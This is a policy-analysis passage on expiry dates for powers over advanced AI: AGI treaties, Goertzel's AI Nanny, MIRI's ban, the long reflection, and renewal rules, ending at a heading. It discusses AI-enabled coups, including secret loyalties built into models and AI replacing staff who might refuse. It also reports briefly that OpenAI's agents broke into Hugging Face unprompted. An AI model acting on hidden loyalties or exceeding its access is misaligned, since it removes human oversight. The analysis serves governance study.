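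The treaty describes itself as the basis of an interim arrangement. Members must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. If AGI had not arrived by 2045, members would have to settle the permanent rules without the experience and AI advice they had waited for.

Under the treaty, an expert committee would decide "if necessary" when AGI had arrived, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The treaty does not say who appoints the committee or who decides that one is necessary. Neither question is on its list of major decisions, so a simple majority could apparently settle both, and the United States would have that majority. An American government could then delay the start of the five years, although it could not move the 2045 deadline without amending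 the treaty.

The treaty also has no provision for what happens if members miss the deadline. Intelsat's interim agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it. MacAskill's text can be read as working the same way, because it sets a deadline for new arrangements but no date on which the old ones end. If the treaty did lapse, it would be unclear who owned the project's models and whether the limit on training still applied.

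The voting rules make the missing default more important. Votes would be proportional to shares. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the eight other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained large models without permission or attacked a member. Later investors could buy the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States would have by itself, while amendments to the treaty would need two-thirds.

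The United States could therefore block any amendment that reduced its share. To pass an amendment of its own, it would need another 14.7 percentage points, almost everything the other founders hold. If the interim terms continue by default, the United States, which has the most to lose from renegotiation, could keep them by refusing to agree to new ones. MacAskill accepts the American majority for the sake of political feasibility, which comes first in his list of aims for the project. The list is in roughly descending order of importance, and avoiding permanent decisions comes last.

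The treaty might even let the United States amend it alone. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote, and the text does not specify whether their shares count towards the total. If they do not, and companies buy the whole 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, which is more than two-thirds. The same could happen before anyone buys those shares. The main proposal guards against this by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree to major decisions, but the treaty text omits this requirement, probably by oversight.

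It also omits two protections in the main proposal. Leaders of every founding member could shut down the project's data centres. The project would also encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

The project's promises to outsiders are also interim. Countries that stay outside the project but are in good standing would receive part of the profits and a commitment that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. MacAskill and Hadshar think these promises matter because countries afraid of a world government might steal the models or attack the data centres. But nothing in the treaty protects the promises when members renegotiate it, and by then the outsiders might have little bargaining power left.

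### A caretaker AI with a 200-year term

Other proposals would give temporary control to an AI system. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagines a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over a huge number of robots. It would delay the "Singularity", the moment when AI far beyond human intelligence transforms the world, until people knew how to bring it about safely.

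He would program the AI Nanny with a set of goals:

- hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years
- help to abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of ordinary goods
- prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to pursue its other goals
- avoid changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence
- avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance
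- listen to thoughtful people who suggest that it has misunderstood its goals

Goertzel argues that nobody can stop technology from advancing, and that ever smaller groups will be able to cause ever greater harm. He expects human institutions to be too slow to prevent this. He wants a limited term because he thinks a permanent or very long restriction on new technology would be undesirable, but he admits that 200 years is somewhat arbitrary.

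If people still didn't know how to create a safe Singularity when the 200 years ended, he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of centuries, perhaps with a better condition for giving up control. He does not say who would decide on this renewal. He accepts that if people solved the problem after 20 years, they would have to wait another 180, although an instruction to hand over "within" 200 years would seem to allow an earlier date.

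The handover also conflicts with the Nanny's other duties. Its successor has to be a more intelligent system, the kind of technology the Nanny is supposed to prevent. The Nanny would have to let people build such a system, and would have to judge when it was safe. If no safe successor existed at the end of the term, the Nanny would have to break its mandate or hand the world to an unsafe system.

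LessWrong's *Nanny AI* reports an objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who think programming a safe Nanny would mean solving most of the problems of building a "Friendly AI", a superintelligence that reliably does what is good for people. If so, a Nanny would save little time. Goertzel thinks a Nanny would be much easier to build, because a Friendly AI would have to keep its goals while repeatedly redesigning itself, whereas a Nanny would hardly change itself.

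That answers only part of the objection, because the designers would still have to specify the Nanny's goals correctly, which Goertzel concedes is a tough problem with no perfect solution. The 200-year limit is one of those goals, so a system that misinterpreted its instructions might misinterpret the limit too. Goertzel writes only "Oops" about the possibility that someone finds a fatal flaw after the launch.

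Goertzel did not always give the Nanny a fixed term. In the abstract of his 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he says people could design it to delay the Singularity permanently or until they understood it better. Both versions would need much the same surveillance and the same robots.

### A ban with no end date

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a halt that is meant to be temporary but has no end date. MIRI argues that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely be catastrophic. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, monitor those above 10²², restrict some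 AI research and move all large clusters of AI chips into supervised facilities. By 2025, about 30 models had already been trained with more than ten times the 10²⁴ limit, and people could keep using such models under the treaty.

The treaty is "of unlimited duration". Scher and colleagues explain that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, and that the halt might have to last decades. They think a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but might also be too short. They prefer a treaty that allows for a long halt, even if leaders later decide a shorter one is enough.

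The explanation of the treaty suggests some conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers might need a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also want strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. However, the treaty's articles do not oblige anyone to lift the ban once these conditions are met.

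Ending the ban would require an amendment approved by consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Either country could therefore keep the ban in force. Parties outside the Council would have no vote on amendments. All parties would meet every three years to review how the treaty was working, but the review conference could not end it.

A country can leave the treaty if its government decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised the country's supreme interests and gives 12 months' notice. During that year, it must let inspectors confirm that it will be unable to develop dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a holder approved by the Executive Council, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the remaining members can still impose sanctions, sabotage its AI projects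 or, as a last resort, bomb them if they have credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond those they readily found in earlier treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days' notice before a state withdraws. They cite North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, as evidence that withdrawal is hard to deter.

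The exit terms would be hardest to apply to the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. If the United States gave notice that it was leaving, the Executive Council would have to approve a holder for its chips. The council might consist only of the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so the United States could reject any holder it disliked. If the two countries never agreed, the treaty would require the United States to disable its own chips, which a government leaving in order to build superintelligence would be unlikely to do.

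The ban has no end date, but the treaty puts a time limit on one of its officials' powers. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the head of the technical body can change the main thresholds in an emergency, but the change lasts at most 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. A country that uses force under the treaty must also announce the conditions on which it will stop, and abide by them. The treaty uses time limits only where the ban would remain in force after they expire.

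The bodies that track chips, inspect data centres and check on researchers would be as permanent as the ban. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse this system, but argue that authoritarian rule is a greater danger without the treaty, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. That is a reason to have the system, but not necessarily to keep every part of it for as long as the ban lasts.

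The Non-Proliferation Treaty, one of the main models for these proposals, is a precedent for a prohibition that began with a limited term. It took effect in 1970 for 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. For a domestic law, this would be called a conversion, but few people regard the extension as a failure, because the danger had not passed.

### The long reflection

EA Forum's *Long reflection* describes a proposal with three stages. Humanity would first reduce the risk of extinction and similar catastrophes to a very low level, then pause to work out what it values (the "long reflection"), and finally act on its conclusions. The Global Priorities Institute, quoted by Stocker, suggests that people might use improved cognitive abilities to help them reflect.

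According to *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, supporters of the reflection want to rule out substantial space settlement and technological enhancement of humans until it is complete. Ruling out enhancement fits poorly with the suggestion that people might think better with enhanced minds. The ban on settlement would have to hold everywhere for the whole period, since a single group of settlers could claim resources that everyone else was still discussing.

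*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* discusses Hanson's objection that a long reflection would need intrusive worldwide coordination. Whoever enforced it would have to restrain every government, company and rich enthusiast, and on most proposed timescales would have to do so for longer than any state has lasted. An authority strong enough to do this might never end.

One reason is that people have no agreed test for whether humanity has worked out what is valuable, whereas they can check whether a date has passed or a regulator has started operating. The authority would probably have to judge this itself, and it could always point to some group that was still unconvinced. Ending the reflection would also mean permitting actions that nobody could undo. A cautious authority could sincerely argue for one more century every time the question came up, because waiting would always seem to be the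 reversible choice.

*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues, however, that limiting physical progress while waiting could damage people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. If so, a society might become worse at answering its question the longer it reflected, and so take even longer to finish.

*Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that the disagreement is about values. Hanson does not particularly want the future to be good by present human standards, so he sees little benefit in a pause meant to achieve that. This may explain why he rates the benefits so low, but someone who shares the supporters' values could still fear an authority that never ended.

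Supporters can also say that they favor no particular outcome. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* maintains that choosing never to leave Earth, after finishing its reflection, would be a legitimate way for humanity to use its potential. This openness makes the proposal fairer to people with different ideals, but it also makes abuse harder to detect, because a free decision to stay on Earth would look much like a ban on leaving imposed by an authority.

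A more promising reply is to restrict much less. In his essay on better futures, MacAskill suggests that a new space treaty could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement. He also describes limits on the use of space resources that could be temporary, or could start only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's economy. Enforcing such limits would mean monitoring launches, and people could keep changing nearly everything about life on Earth. This would require much less authority, but it would no longer protect the reflection from upheavals caused by other new technologies.

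### What expires, and what follows

The effect of a sunset clause depends on whether it ends a power, an institution or a prohibition. When a power expires, its holder can no longer use it lawfully. When an institution expires, something has to replace it or take over what it owned, which for an AGI project would include the models. When a prohibition expires, everyone it restrained is free again, including the most reckless developer. Automatic expiry can therefore protect people from a government's emergency powers but could restart a race to build superintelligence.

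| Proposal | What expires | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reauthorisation clauses | Any major new law or institution | 20 years, for example, or a set amount of computation | It ends unless renewed |
| Draft AGI treaty | An institution's interim rules | Five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever is sooner | New rules; no stated default if talks fail |
| AI Nanny, 2011 version | An AI system's power over the world | Within 200 years | A more intelligent AI takes over, or people relaunch the Nanny |
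| MIRI's draft treaty | Nothing, apart from emergency changes to thresholds after 30 days | No date for the ban | The ban continues unless the Executive Council amends it |
| Long reflection | A prohibition on space settlement and enhancement | When humanity has worked out what it values | Humanity acts on its conclusions |

Only the reauthorisation clauses have both a definite end and a clear default. The AI Nanny has an end date but also requires a safe successor, and the long reflection requires something close to a moral consensus. Such a successor or consensus may never exist. A reauthorisation clause ends an arrangement whether or not anyone is ready, which is tolerable for a law on space resources but much less so for the only body that controls a superintelligence.

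## Would an expiry date bind a holder who commands advanced AI?

MacAskill's draft treaty would give its members up to five years after the arrival of AGI to agree on permanent rules. By then, the project that built AGI might be able to ignore them. The argument for this worry has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A holder gives up a power on its expiry date when other people can make staying on costly. These people include judges, legislators who control the budget, officials, soldiers, workers, voters and rival states.
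2. Advanced AI could do much of the work for which the holder now depends on such people.
3. An expiry date would therefore bind a holder who commands advanced AI less than it binds a holder today.

The argument applies to holders who can use the AI themselves, such as an international project or a government that has automated its police. It applies much less to a commerce secretary who can only order companies to switch off their models, because better models do not give her more power.

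### Why holders obey dates

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats policing rulers as a coordination problem. Rulers respect a limit only when it is in their interest to do so, which it usually is if enough citizens would resist a violation together. But a violation affects citizens differently, and each has to guess whether the others will resist.

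Clear public rules make that guess easier. Hadfield and Weingast (2014) argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that ordinary people can enforce law without a central authority, for example by refusing to cooperate with offenders, but they need a shared standard for what counts as an offence. An expiry date is a very good standard because, as Lauenroth argued, it is harder to stretch than a limit on what a power may be used for.

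Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, applies the idea to elections, arguing that a known electoral calendar gives citizens a public signal to resist together if the ruler cancels a vote or blatantly rigs it. In the model in Fearon's 2006 draft, a ruler divides the country's resources among n citizens each period and keeps the rest. A citizen who protests loses c, and the ruler falls if at least k citizens protest. Nobody wants to protest alone, so if everyone expects the others to stay at home, the ruler can take everything. This is the only stable outcome if citizens see only their own share and small protests go unnoticed. A cancelled election lets citizens coordinate because they all see it at the same time.

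A fixed schedule of elections also spares citizens from having to rebel on ambiguous evidence. Suppose that an honest ruler's policies turn out well with probability α, and that citizens see only the result. Without elections, they can keep the ruler honest only by rebelling whenever times are bad. If each rebellion does them harm c, they suffer an average harm of c(1 − α) per period even under an honest ruler. With elections, they can vote a ruler out and need to rebel only against one who refuses to leave.

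Unlike an election, an expiry date does not reveal what other citizens think of the ruler. It gives citizens a public signal to resist, but only if the holder openly keeps the powers after the date. Renewal, conversion, substitution and savings clauses all let the holder continue lawfully, so there is no obvious moment to resist. Fearon sees a similar weakness in his own theory, because elected rulers often dismantle democracy in steps that are each too small to show that the time for rebellion has come.

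The people whose refusal matters most are often those who carry out the holder's orders. *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law* (Dragu and Polborn, 2013) models a ruler who can order something illegal but needs administrators, such as police and soldiers, to do it. An administrator who obeys may later be prosecuted or dismissed. The expected penalty is t × s × K, where t is the chance that the ruler loses power, s is the chance that someone then holds the administrator to account, and K is the penalty, which grows with the effort the administrator put in.

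The ruler is less likely to fall if the administrators work hard, so each administrator's risk depends on what the others do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s, the chance of being punished if the ruler falls, is 50%, and that the ruler has a 10% chance of falling if everyone obeys but a 60% chance if everyone refuses. An administrator who expects colleagues to obey would put the risk of punishment for joining in at 5%, while one who expects them to refuse would put it at 30% and be more likely to refuse too. Dragu and Polborn argue that widely known laws can lead administrators to expect their colleagues to refuse. A ruler who expects half-hearted work on an illegal policy may choose a legal one.

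An expiry date can turn a legal order into an illegal one overnight, and every officer can know this in advance. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, makes a related argument that limits on rulers arise from their need for supporters. Supporters must be able to trust a leader's promises to reward them, so he has a reason to accept checks on his own power.

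Both theories fit much of the historical record. Rome's decemvirs fell when their soldiers turned against them, and when presidents failed to evade term limits, popular resistance was usually the reason. But both theories are models and don't measure how often a clear date has decided the outcome.

### How AI could replace people who might refuse

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Their analysis covers leaders who are already in office and break the rules to stay there. They describe three routes:

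- Heads of government or military commanders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them, so they would no longer need people's support.
- Developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems. A military robot might pass every security test and still obey a hidden master once the army had deployed it.
- A few senior people could have exclusive access to AI that was far better than any human at strategy, persuasion, weapons design or hacking.

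All three would weaken the current means of enforcing an expiry date. A court depends on officials to carry out its orders, so a judgment that a power had expired would achieve little if the officials were AI systems that obeyed the holder. A legislature can refuse to pay an army, but robots would keep serving without pay, and a holder who owned an automated economy might not need the legislature's money. Strikes would lose their force once AI did the strikers' work. In Fearon's model, surveillance would raise c, the cost of protesting, and automated police would raise k, the number of protesters needed to succeed. If k became larger than the whole population, even a unanimous protest would fail, and a public signal would be useless.

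Automation might also make the remaining human staff more obedient. In the earlier invented example of police and soldiers, if AI now does 80% of the work and every human refuses an illegal order, the ruler loses only a fifth of the total effort. If the ruler's chance of falling declines in a straight line as effort rises, it is now 20% instead of 60%. An officer who obeys while every human colleague refuses then faces a 10% risk of punishment instead of 30%. The holder could therefore weaken the threat of refusal without replacing everyone.

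Much of this is speculative. Today's AI cannot staff an army or run a tax office unaided, and robots may lag far behind software. The AI systems might also refuse to serve a holder past the expiry date, since their developers could train them to obey the law. Such systems might stop work on that date more reliably than any official, but MacAskill expects that the first AGI project would, by default, make its systems obey its own board. A holder might also lose control of the AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone ordering them to, and a leader who used AI to stay in power would have few people left to turn to if it disobeyed.

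### How much less a date might bind

A simple model by the political scientist Adam Przeworski, which Fearon develops slightly, suggests roughly how large the effect is. Two parties can share power through elections, or either can try to seize it permanently by force. Let q be a party's chance of succeeding by force, p its chance of winning an election, and d the share of the country's wealth that fighting would destroy. The party accepts elections if p is at least (1 − d) × q.

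Suppose that a holder without advanced AI would win a fight half the time and that fighting would destroy 40% of the wealth. That holder would respect an expiry date if its chance of regaining power lawfully were at least 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%. Now suppose that advanced AI would let the holder win 95% of the time and destroy only 5% of the wealth. These numbers reflect Forethought's view that a superintelligence might disarm other armies without bloodshed. The holder would then respect the expiry date only if its chance of regaining power lawfully were at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

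Fearon doubts that the model explains why countries hold elections, because two parties could just as well take turns in office or toss a coin. The numbers used here are also invented, and the model leaves out conscience, habit and concern for reputation, which may matter a lot to some leaders. But it shows that a holder's respect for the rules depends on both the odds of winning by force and the damage that force would do, and advanced AI could change both.

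### Why the date might still hold

A single holder may never command the most capable AI. Several companies in the United States and China build advanced systems, and Forethought acknowledges that competitors might soon catch up with the first AGI project. If courts, opposition parties and other states had comparable AI, the holder's AI would give it no special advantage. This objection is strong when the holder is a national government that buys AI from several suppliers. It is weaker for the more ambitious proposals, which aim to stop anyone else from catching up. MacAskill's treaty, for instance, would bar members from training large models without the project's approval, which would remove the competition that might have made the holder give up power.

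The date could also arrive before the holder was strong enough to ignore it. If the holder is equally likely to reach that strength at any time in the next ten years, a one-year term would expire first in nine cases out of ten, and a five-year term in half of them. Short terms therefore help, as long as someone refuses a renewal in time. If the legislature renews a one-year power nine times because the holder has always behaved well, the holder keeps it for ten years. Good behaviour in the early years would show little, since a holder who was still weak would have good reason to comply. Legislators would need to refuse by the last renewal date on which a refusal still worked, and they probably wouldn't know which date that was.

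Members of a coalition might keep a physical way to refuse cooperation. Forethought suggests that other countries could threaten war, or withhold essential components for making chips, until the leading project gave them access to its models. Countries that control chip equipment can withhold it without needing anyone inside the project to obey them, and a holder who lost its supply could not simply order more. But a project with a large stock of working chips could carry on for some time, perhaps long enough to develop its own supply. If the project's members included every country in the chip supply chain, they would have to be willing to use their leverage against one another.

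AI could also help citizens. A public AI system might read every government order and announce within minutes that a ministry was still using an expired power or had moved it to another statute. Election monitoring is an encouraging precedent. Fearon cites a study of Armenia's 2003 presidential election in which monitors visited polling stations more or less at random, and the incumbent's first-round vote was almost 6% lower on average at the stations they visited. But Fearon also reports that when many groups monitor an election, they often send confusing signals. Thousands of AI monitors, some of them run by the holder, could leave citizens unsure whether a violation had occurred, and even a clear finding would help only if people could still act on it.

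Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that if a superintelligent AI held limited authority over people, accountability, the ability to contest its decisions and the ability to shut it down would weaken together. Each depends on people understanding what the authority is doing. If citizens can't follow its reasoning, a court, a parliamentary committee and a free press no longer give them three independent protections. The argument is theoretical, without data, and concerns an AI that governs rather than a person who governs with its help. But a legislature might face much the same difficulty if a holder's AI wrote the case for renewal.

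One objection is that a holder of power in a very rich society could lose little by stepping down. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that constitutions last partly because they lower the stakes of politics for both citizens and powerful groups. But wealth alone does not lower the stakes. If AI makes an economy a thousand times larger, power over it also becomes more valuable, and the calculation in Przeworski's model stays the same.

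A guaranteed share for the loser makes the holder much more willing to accept the rules, though. Suppose a former holder keeps a life that it judges 90% as good as staying in power, while a failed attempt to seize power leaves it with nothing. If p is its chance of holding power lawfully, the holder with powerful AI accepts the rules when p + 0.9(1 − p) is at least 0.9025, which requires a p of only 2.5%. For a leader who mainly wants comfort and safety, abundance could be the best reason to hope that an expiry date will hold.

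Such a leader would have to believe the guarantee, even though successors could break it once the leader had given up the AI. The leader might also fear prosecution for earlier abuses. Penalties that discourage officials from obeying illegal orders can make the leader more determined to stay in power. Wealth would not satisfy a leader who wanted to decide how the future goes.

These objections make the conclusion much less certain for short-term powers and for governments with equally capable rivals. They weaken it less for a single AGI project that has a term of several years and most of whose members would lose something by challenging the project.

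### How far AI could advance within one term

METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. Among later estimates, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter measure, which requires an 80% success rate, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

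A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year (2³), 64-fold in two years (2⁶) and about 33,000-fold in five (2¹⁵). The table compares this rate with METR's two.

| Length of term | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 1 year | 17-fold | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years | 290-fold | 64-fold | 11-fold |
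| 5 years | 1.5 million-fold | 33,000-fold | 380-fold |
| 7 years | 440 million-fold | 2.1 million-fold | 4,100-fold |

In the spring of 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. If that horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about three working weeks after one year, half a working year after two, and roughly 260 working years after five, though it is hard to say what a task of that length would be.

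The five-year figures are too uncertain to use as forecasts, because small differences in the doubling time produce very large differences over five years, and the fastest estimate rests on only two years of data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. METR added newer figures in June 2026 but did not consider them robust. A correction in March had reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. Shortages of chips, electricity or money could slow progress, while AI that does AI research could speed it up.

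The horizon is also a poor measure of political power, so a 64-fold longer horizon does not make a holder 64 times stronger. It is measured mostly on software tasks with clear answers, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough to run a police force. But even the slowest rate in the table suggests that legislators who grant a power for five years can't judge from today's AI what the holder will be able to do when the power expires.

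That matters most for proposals with long terms. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme's seven-year term is not as worrying as its length suggests, because the Energy Department would test AI rather than use it to govern. A five-year interim period for an AGI project is more worrying, because the project would direct the AI systems as they improved.

The same figures show the limits of MacAskill's idea of measuring terms in computation. If computing doubled annually, his 20-year term would last 3.9 years, and a horizon that doubled every four months would grow about 3,300-fold in that time. If computing doubled every six months, the term would be shorter, but the horizon would still grow about 150-fold. Better methods let developers do more with the same computation, so a term measured this way could end long after AI had become far more capable. The term would also be based on the whole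 world's computing, while the danger depends on how far the holder is ahead of everyone else.

### What a holder could do before the date

A holder could leave office on the expiry date and still lose very little, having made permanent changes before then. The project that first built superintelligence could decide whom the system obeyed, disarm other countries or claim resources in space. It could also build secret loyalties into models that its successors would go on using. All of this might be lawful while the power lasted, in which case there would be no public violation to help people organize resistance.

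Intelsat shows a mild form of this problem, since the United States had secured the early decisions it cared about most by the time it gave up its majority. The result suited most other members. A lasting decision about whom a superintelligence obeys would be much harder to live with if it was wrong, and later votes might not be able to change it. A shorter term leaves less time for such decisions but could also encourage a holder to rush them.

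A transitional authority that is supposed to end the danger from AI may have to take irreversible steps, such as destroying chips, dismantling laboratories or preventing others from building a rival system. Its supporters could reasonably argue that the danger has not ended if it returns when the authority's powers expire. But each of these measures also removes someone who could have forced the authority to give up those powers.

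Unlike a pandemic, the emergency might also never visibly end. AI developers keep finding ways to build more capable systems with less computation, so a limit on computation that kept the world safe one year might be too loose the next. The authority could honestly report at every renewal that the danger had grown. A year without incidents would not settle whether the powers were still needed, just as it did not in Britain's debates on terrorism powers.

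Much of the evidence would come from secret tests on the holder's own models, and legislators might need the holder's AI to interpret it. They could compare the findings with those of an independent laboratory if one still had systems of similar ability. No such laboratory would exist if a single project had stopped everyone else from building such systems.

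## Which renewal rules give an expiry date the best chance of holding?

A renewal rule can restrain only a holder whom someone can challenge. Most of the powers over AI now before legislatures would belong to governments that still depend on courts, budgets and elections, so the wording of the rule matters a good deal. Many laws require only a simple majority, shortly before the deadline, on a motion that the government has drafted. Drafters can improve on that, but nearly every improvement makes powers harder to keep, including those that people still need.

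### Rising majorities

The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed that the longer an emergency lasts, the more legislators should have to agree to continue it. He had in mind democracies that suffer occasional terrorist attacks and respond by detaining people on suspicion.

| Stage of the emergency | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | The executive alone |
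| Next two or three months | A simple majority |
| Next two months | 60% |
| Two months after that | 70% |
| Every further two months | 80% |

Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each renewal, rising to 80%, is meant to prevent endless renewal. Short terms alone don't prevent it. Israel's parliament had to renew the country's state of emergency at least once a year, but because a simple majority was enough, the emergency had lasted since the country's creation when Ackerman wrote. He thinks modern societies are too divided to sustain 80% support for long unless attacks continue. The rising threshold also lets doubters vote for the emergency in the first weeks, when people are frightened and it will pass anyway, and say later that they have done their part and it is time to stop. An executive that expects to need opposition votes also has a reason to use its powers carefully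 from the start.

American surveillance law gives a rough idea of how large a supermajority requirement would have to be to block extensions. Congress passed seven extensions of a year or more for the Patriot Act powers or Section 702, with between 59% and 79% of the House vote. A 60% requirement would have stopped one of them, a 70% requirement four, and an 80% requirement all seven. Members would have bargained differently under a higher threshold, so some of these powers might have survived with stricter limits.

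Ackerman's scheme also covers re-declaration. After an emergency lapses, the majority needed to declare a new one falls only gradually, on the same two-month schedule, so a government that has just failed to win the required 80% can't start again the next day with 51%.

A party with enough seats can meet every threshold on its own, as Nayib Bukele's party could with its 90% of El Salvador's assembly. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's alliance won 68% of the seats in 2022, so the 70% step would have forced it to seek votes from outside the alliance. The thresholds also have to be in a constitution, because a government with 55% of the seats could repeal a 60% requirement set by ordinary statute.

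### South Africa's section 37

South Africa put a version of this idea into its constitution before Ackerman wrote. Section 37, as reproduced in Acts Online's *Constitution of the Republic of South Africa, 1996* (1996), limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last up to three months and must follow a public debate. The first needs the votes of a majority of all members, and any later one needs 60%. Any competent court can rule on whether a declaration or an extension is valid. Laws made under the emergency cannot depart from section 37, so the government can't use emergency powers to change these rules.

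Ackerman called this a breakthrough but worried that 60% was too low for a country where one party regularly won large majorities. The African National Congress had 266 of the 400 seats in 1999. By 2020 it had 230, ten short of the 240 needed for 60%. If it had declared a state of emergency over Covid-19, it would have needed opposition votes to extend it after less than four months.

The government instead used the Disaster Management Act of 2002, under which a minister declared a national state of disaster on 15 March 2020. BusinessTech's *South Africa's state of disaster extended by another month* (2021) explains that such a declaration lapses after three months unless the minister extends it, which she could do one month at a time by publishing a notice. Parliament did not have to vote. SAnews' *National State of Disaster on COVID-19 extended* (2022) reported that the minister was still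 extending it two years later, citing a "need to continue augmenting the existing legislation". That extension, the 22nd monthly one, ran to 15 April 2022, but the government ended the state of disaster early that month.

The opposition Democratic Alliance went to court, arguing that the National Assembly had to be able to undo the minister's regulations because her powers were so broad, according to The Post's *DA loses legal challenge regarding the government's emergency powers* (2024). The president, the minister and the Speaker replied that the purpose of a state of emergency was to suspend the normal rules. The Supreme Court of Appeal dismissed the challenge in 2024. The Constitutional Court's judges disagreed when they decided a further appeal in *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026).

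The government's choice benefited citizens in one way, because the pandemic regulations had to comply with the whole Bill of Rights, whereas laws passed under a state of emergency could have departed from parts of it. But one of the world's strictest renewal rules did not limit how long the restrictions lasted, because ministers could act under a looser law. Britain also imposed its lockdowns under a looser law. A time limit is harder to avoid if it applies to an action, such as halting AI training, whichever law officials cite.

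### Approval within weeks

Several bills in the US Congress would end a president's emergency after about 30 days unless Congress approved it. Senator Mike Lee's ARTICLE ONE Act, which a Senate committee approved in 2019 with votes from both parties, would have required another vote every year. Either chamber could have ended an emergency by doing nothing, so Congress would no longer have had to override a veto. Procedural tricks like the one House leaders used in 2025 to avoid a vote on tariffs would also have been much less useful, because avoiding the vote would have ended the emergency.

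Most emergencies in force rely only on IEEPA, the sanctions law, and the bill left these under the existing rules. The exemption spared Congress dozens of routine votes a year, but it also let a president keep a power for longer by relying only on IEEPA.

Pennsylvania adopted a stricter rule in May 2021, when voters narrowly amended the state constitution. Until then, the governor could declare an emergency for 90 days and renew it alone. The legislature voted in June 2020 to end the pandemic emergency, but the state's Supreme Court held that the governor could veto the resolution. An emergency now ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The legislature can also end one at any time without the governor's signature, and the governor may not declare another on "substantially similar" facts without the legislature's approval.

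The effects were quick. Lawmakers ended the pandemic emergency in June. In August they let the opioid emergency lapse, which Governor Tom Wolf had renewed more than a dozen times since 2018. His acting health secretary then used an older disease-control law to order pupils to wear masks. The state's Supreme Court struck down the order in December, blocking the attempt to substitute the older law for emergency powers. But Republicans controlled the legislature and Wolf was a Democrat. The 21-day limit would have been much less of an obstacle to a governor whose party held both chambers.

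A ban on re-declaration depends on what counts as a new set of facts. Deciding that is manageable for a flood or an epidemic, but new AI models appear every few weeks, and a government could say that each one created a new danger. The ban would be harder to evade if it named a kind of danger, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, rather than a particular model.

### Terms that nobody can renew

The strictest rule forbids renewal. According to Ackerman, the Roman Republic appointed about ninety dictators over three centuries, each for at most six months, and none stayed longer. A consul chose the dictator but could not choose himself, so he had little reason to invent an emergency. The dictator also depended on the Senate for money, and Rome did not suspend all its other offices for him, as it had for the decemvirs. The limit failed later, in the first century BC, when Sulla and then Julius Caesar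 took the title backed by armies and ignored it.

Poland's constitution allows a state of emergency of up to 90 days and one extension of up to 60. Ackerman objects that the emergency then has to end whatever is happening in the country, which he calls "an invitation to lawlessness". Poland reached this limit in 2021, after declaring an emergency along its border with Belarus, which was sending migrants across. The government stayed within the law. Shortly before the extension ran out, parliament amended the border law to let the interior minister continue to keep most outsiders away from the area, and he did so until the following summer.

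A non-renewable term works best for a power meant only to buy time, such as an order halting a model for a few weeks while experts examine it. It also suits leadership posts in a transitional authority. If the danger might outlast the term, a ban on renewal is likely to push the government to use another law instead.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

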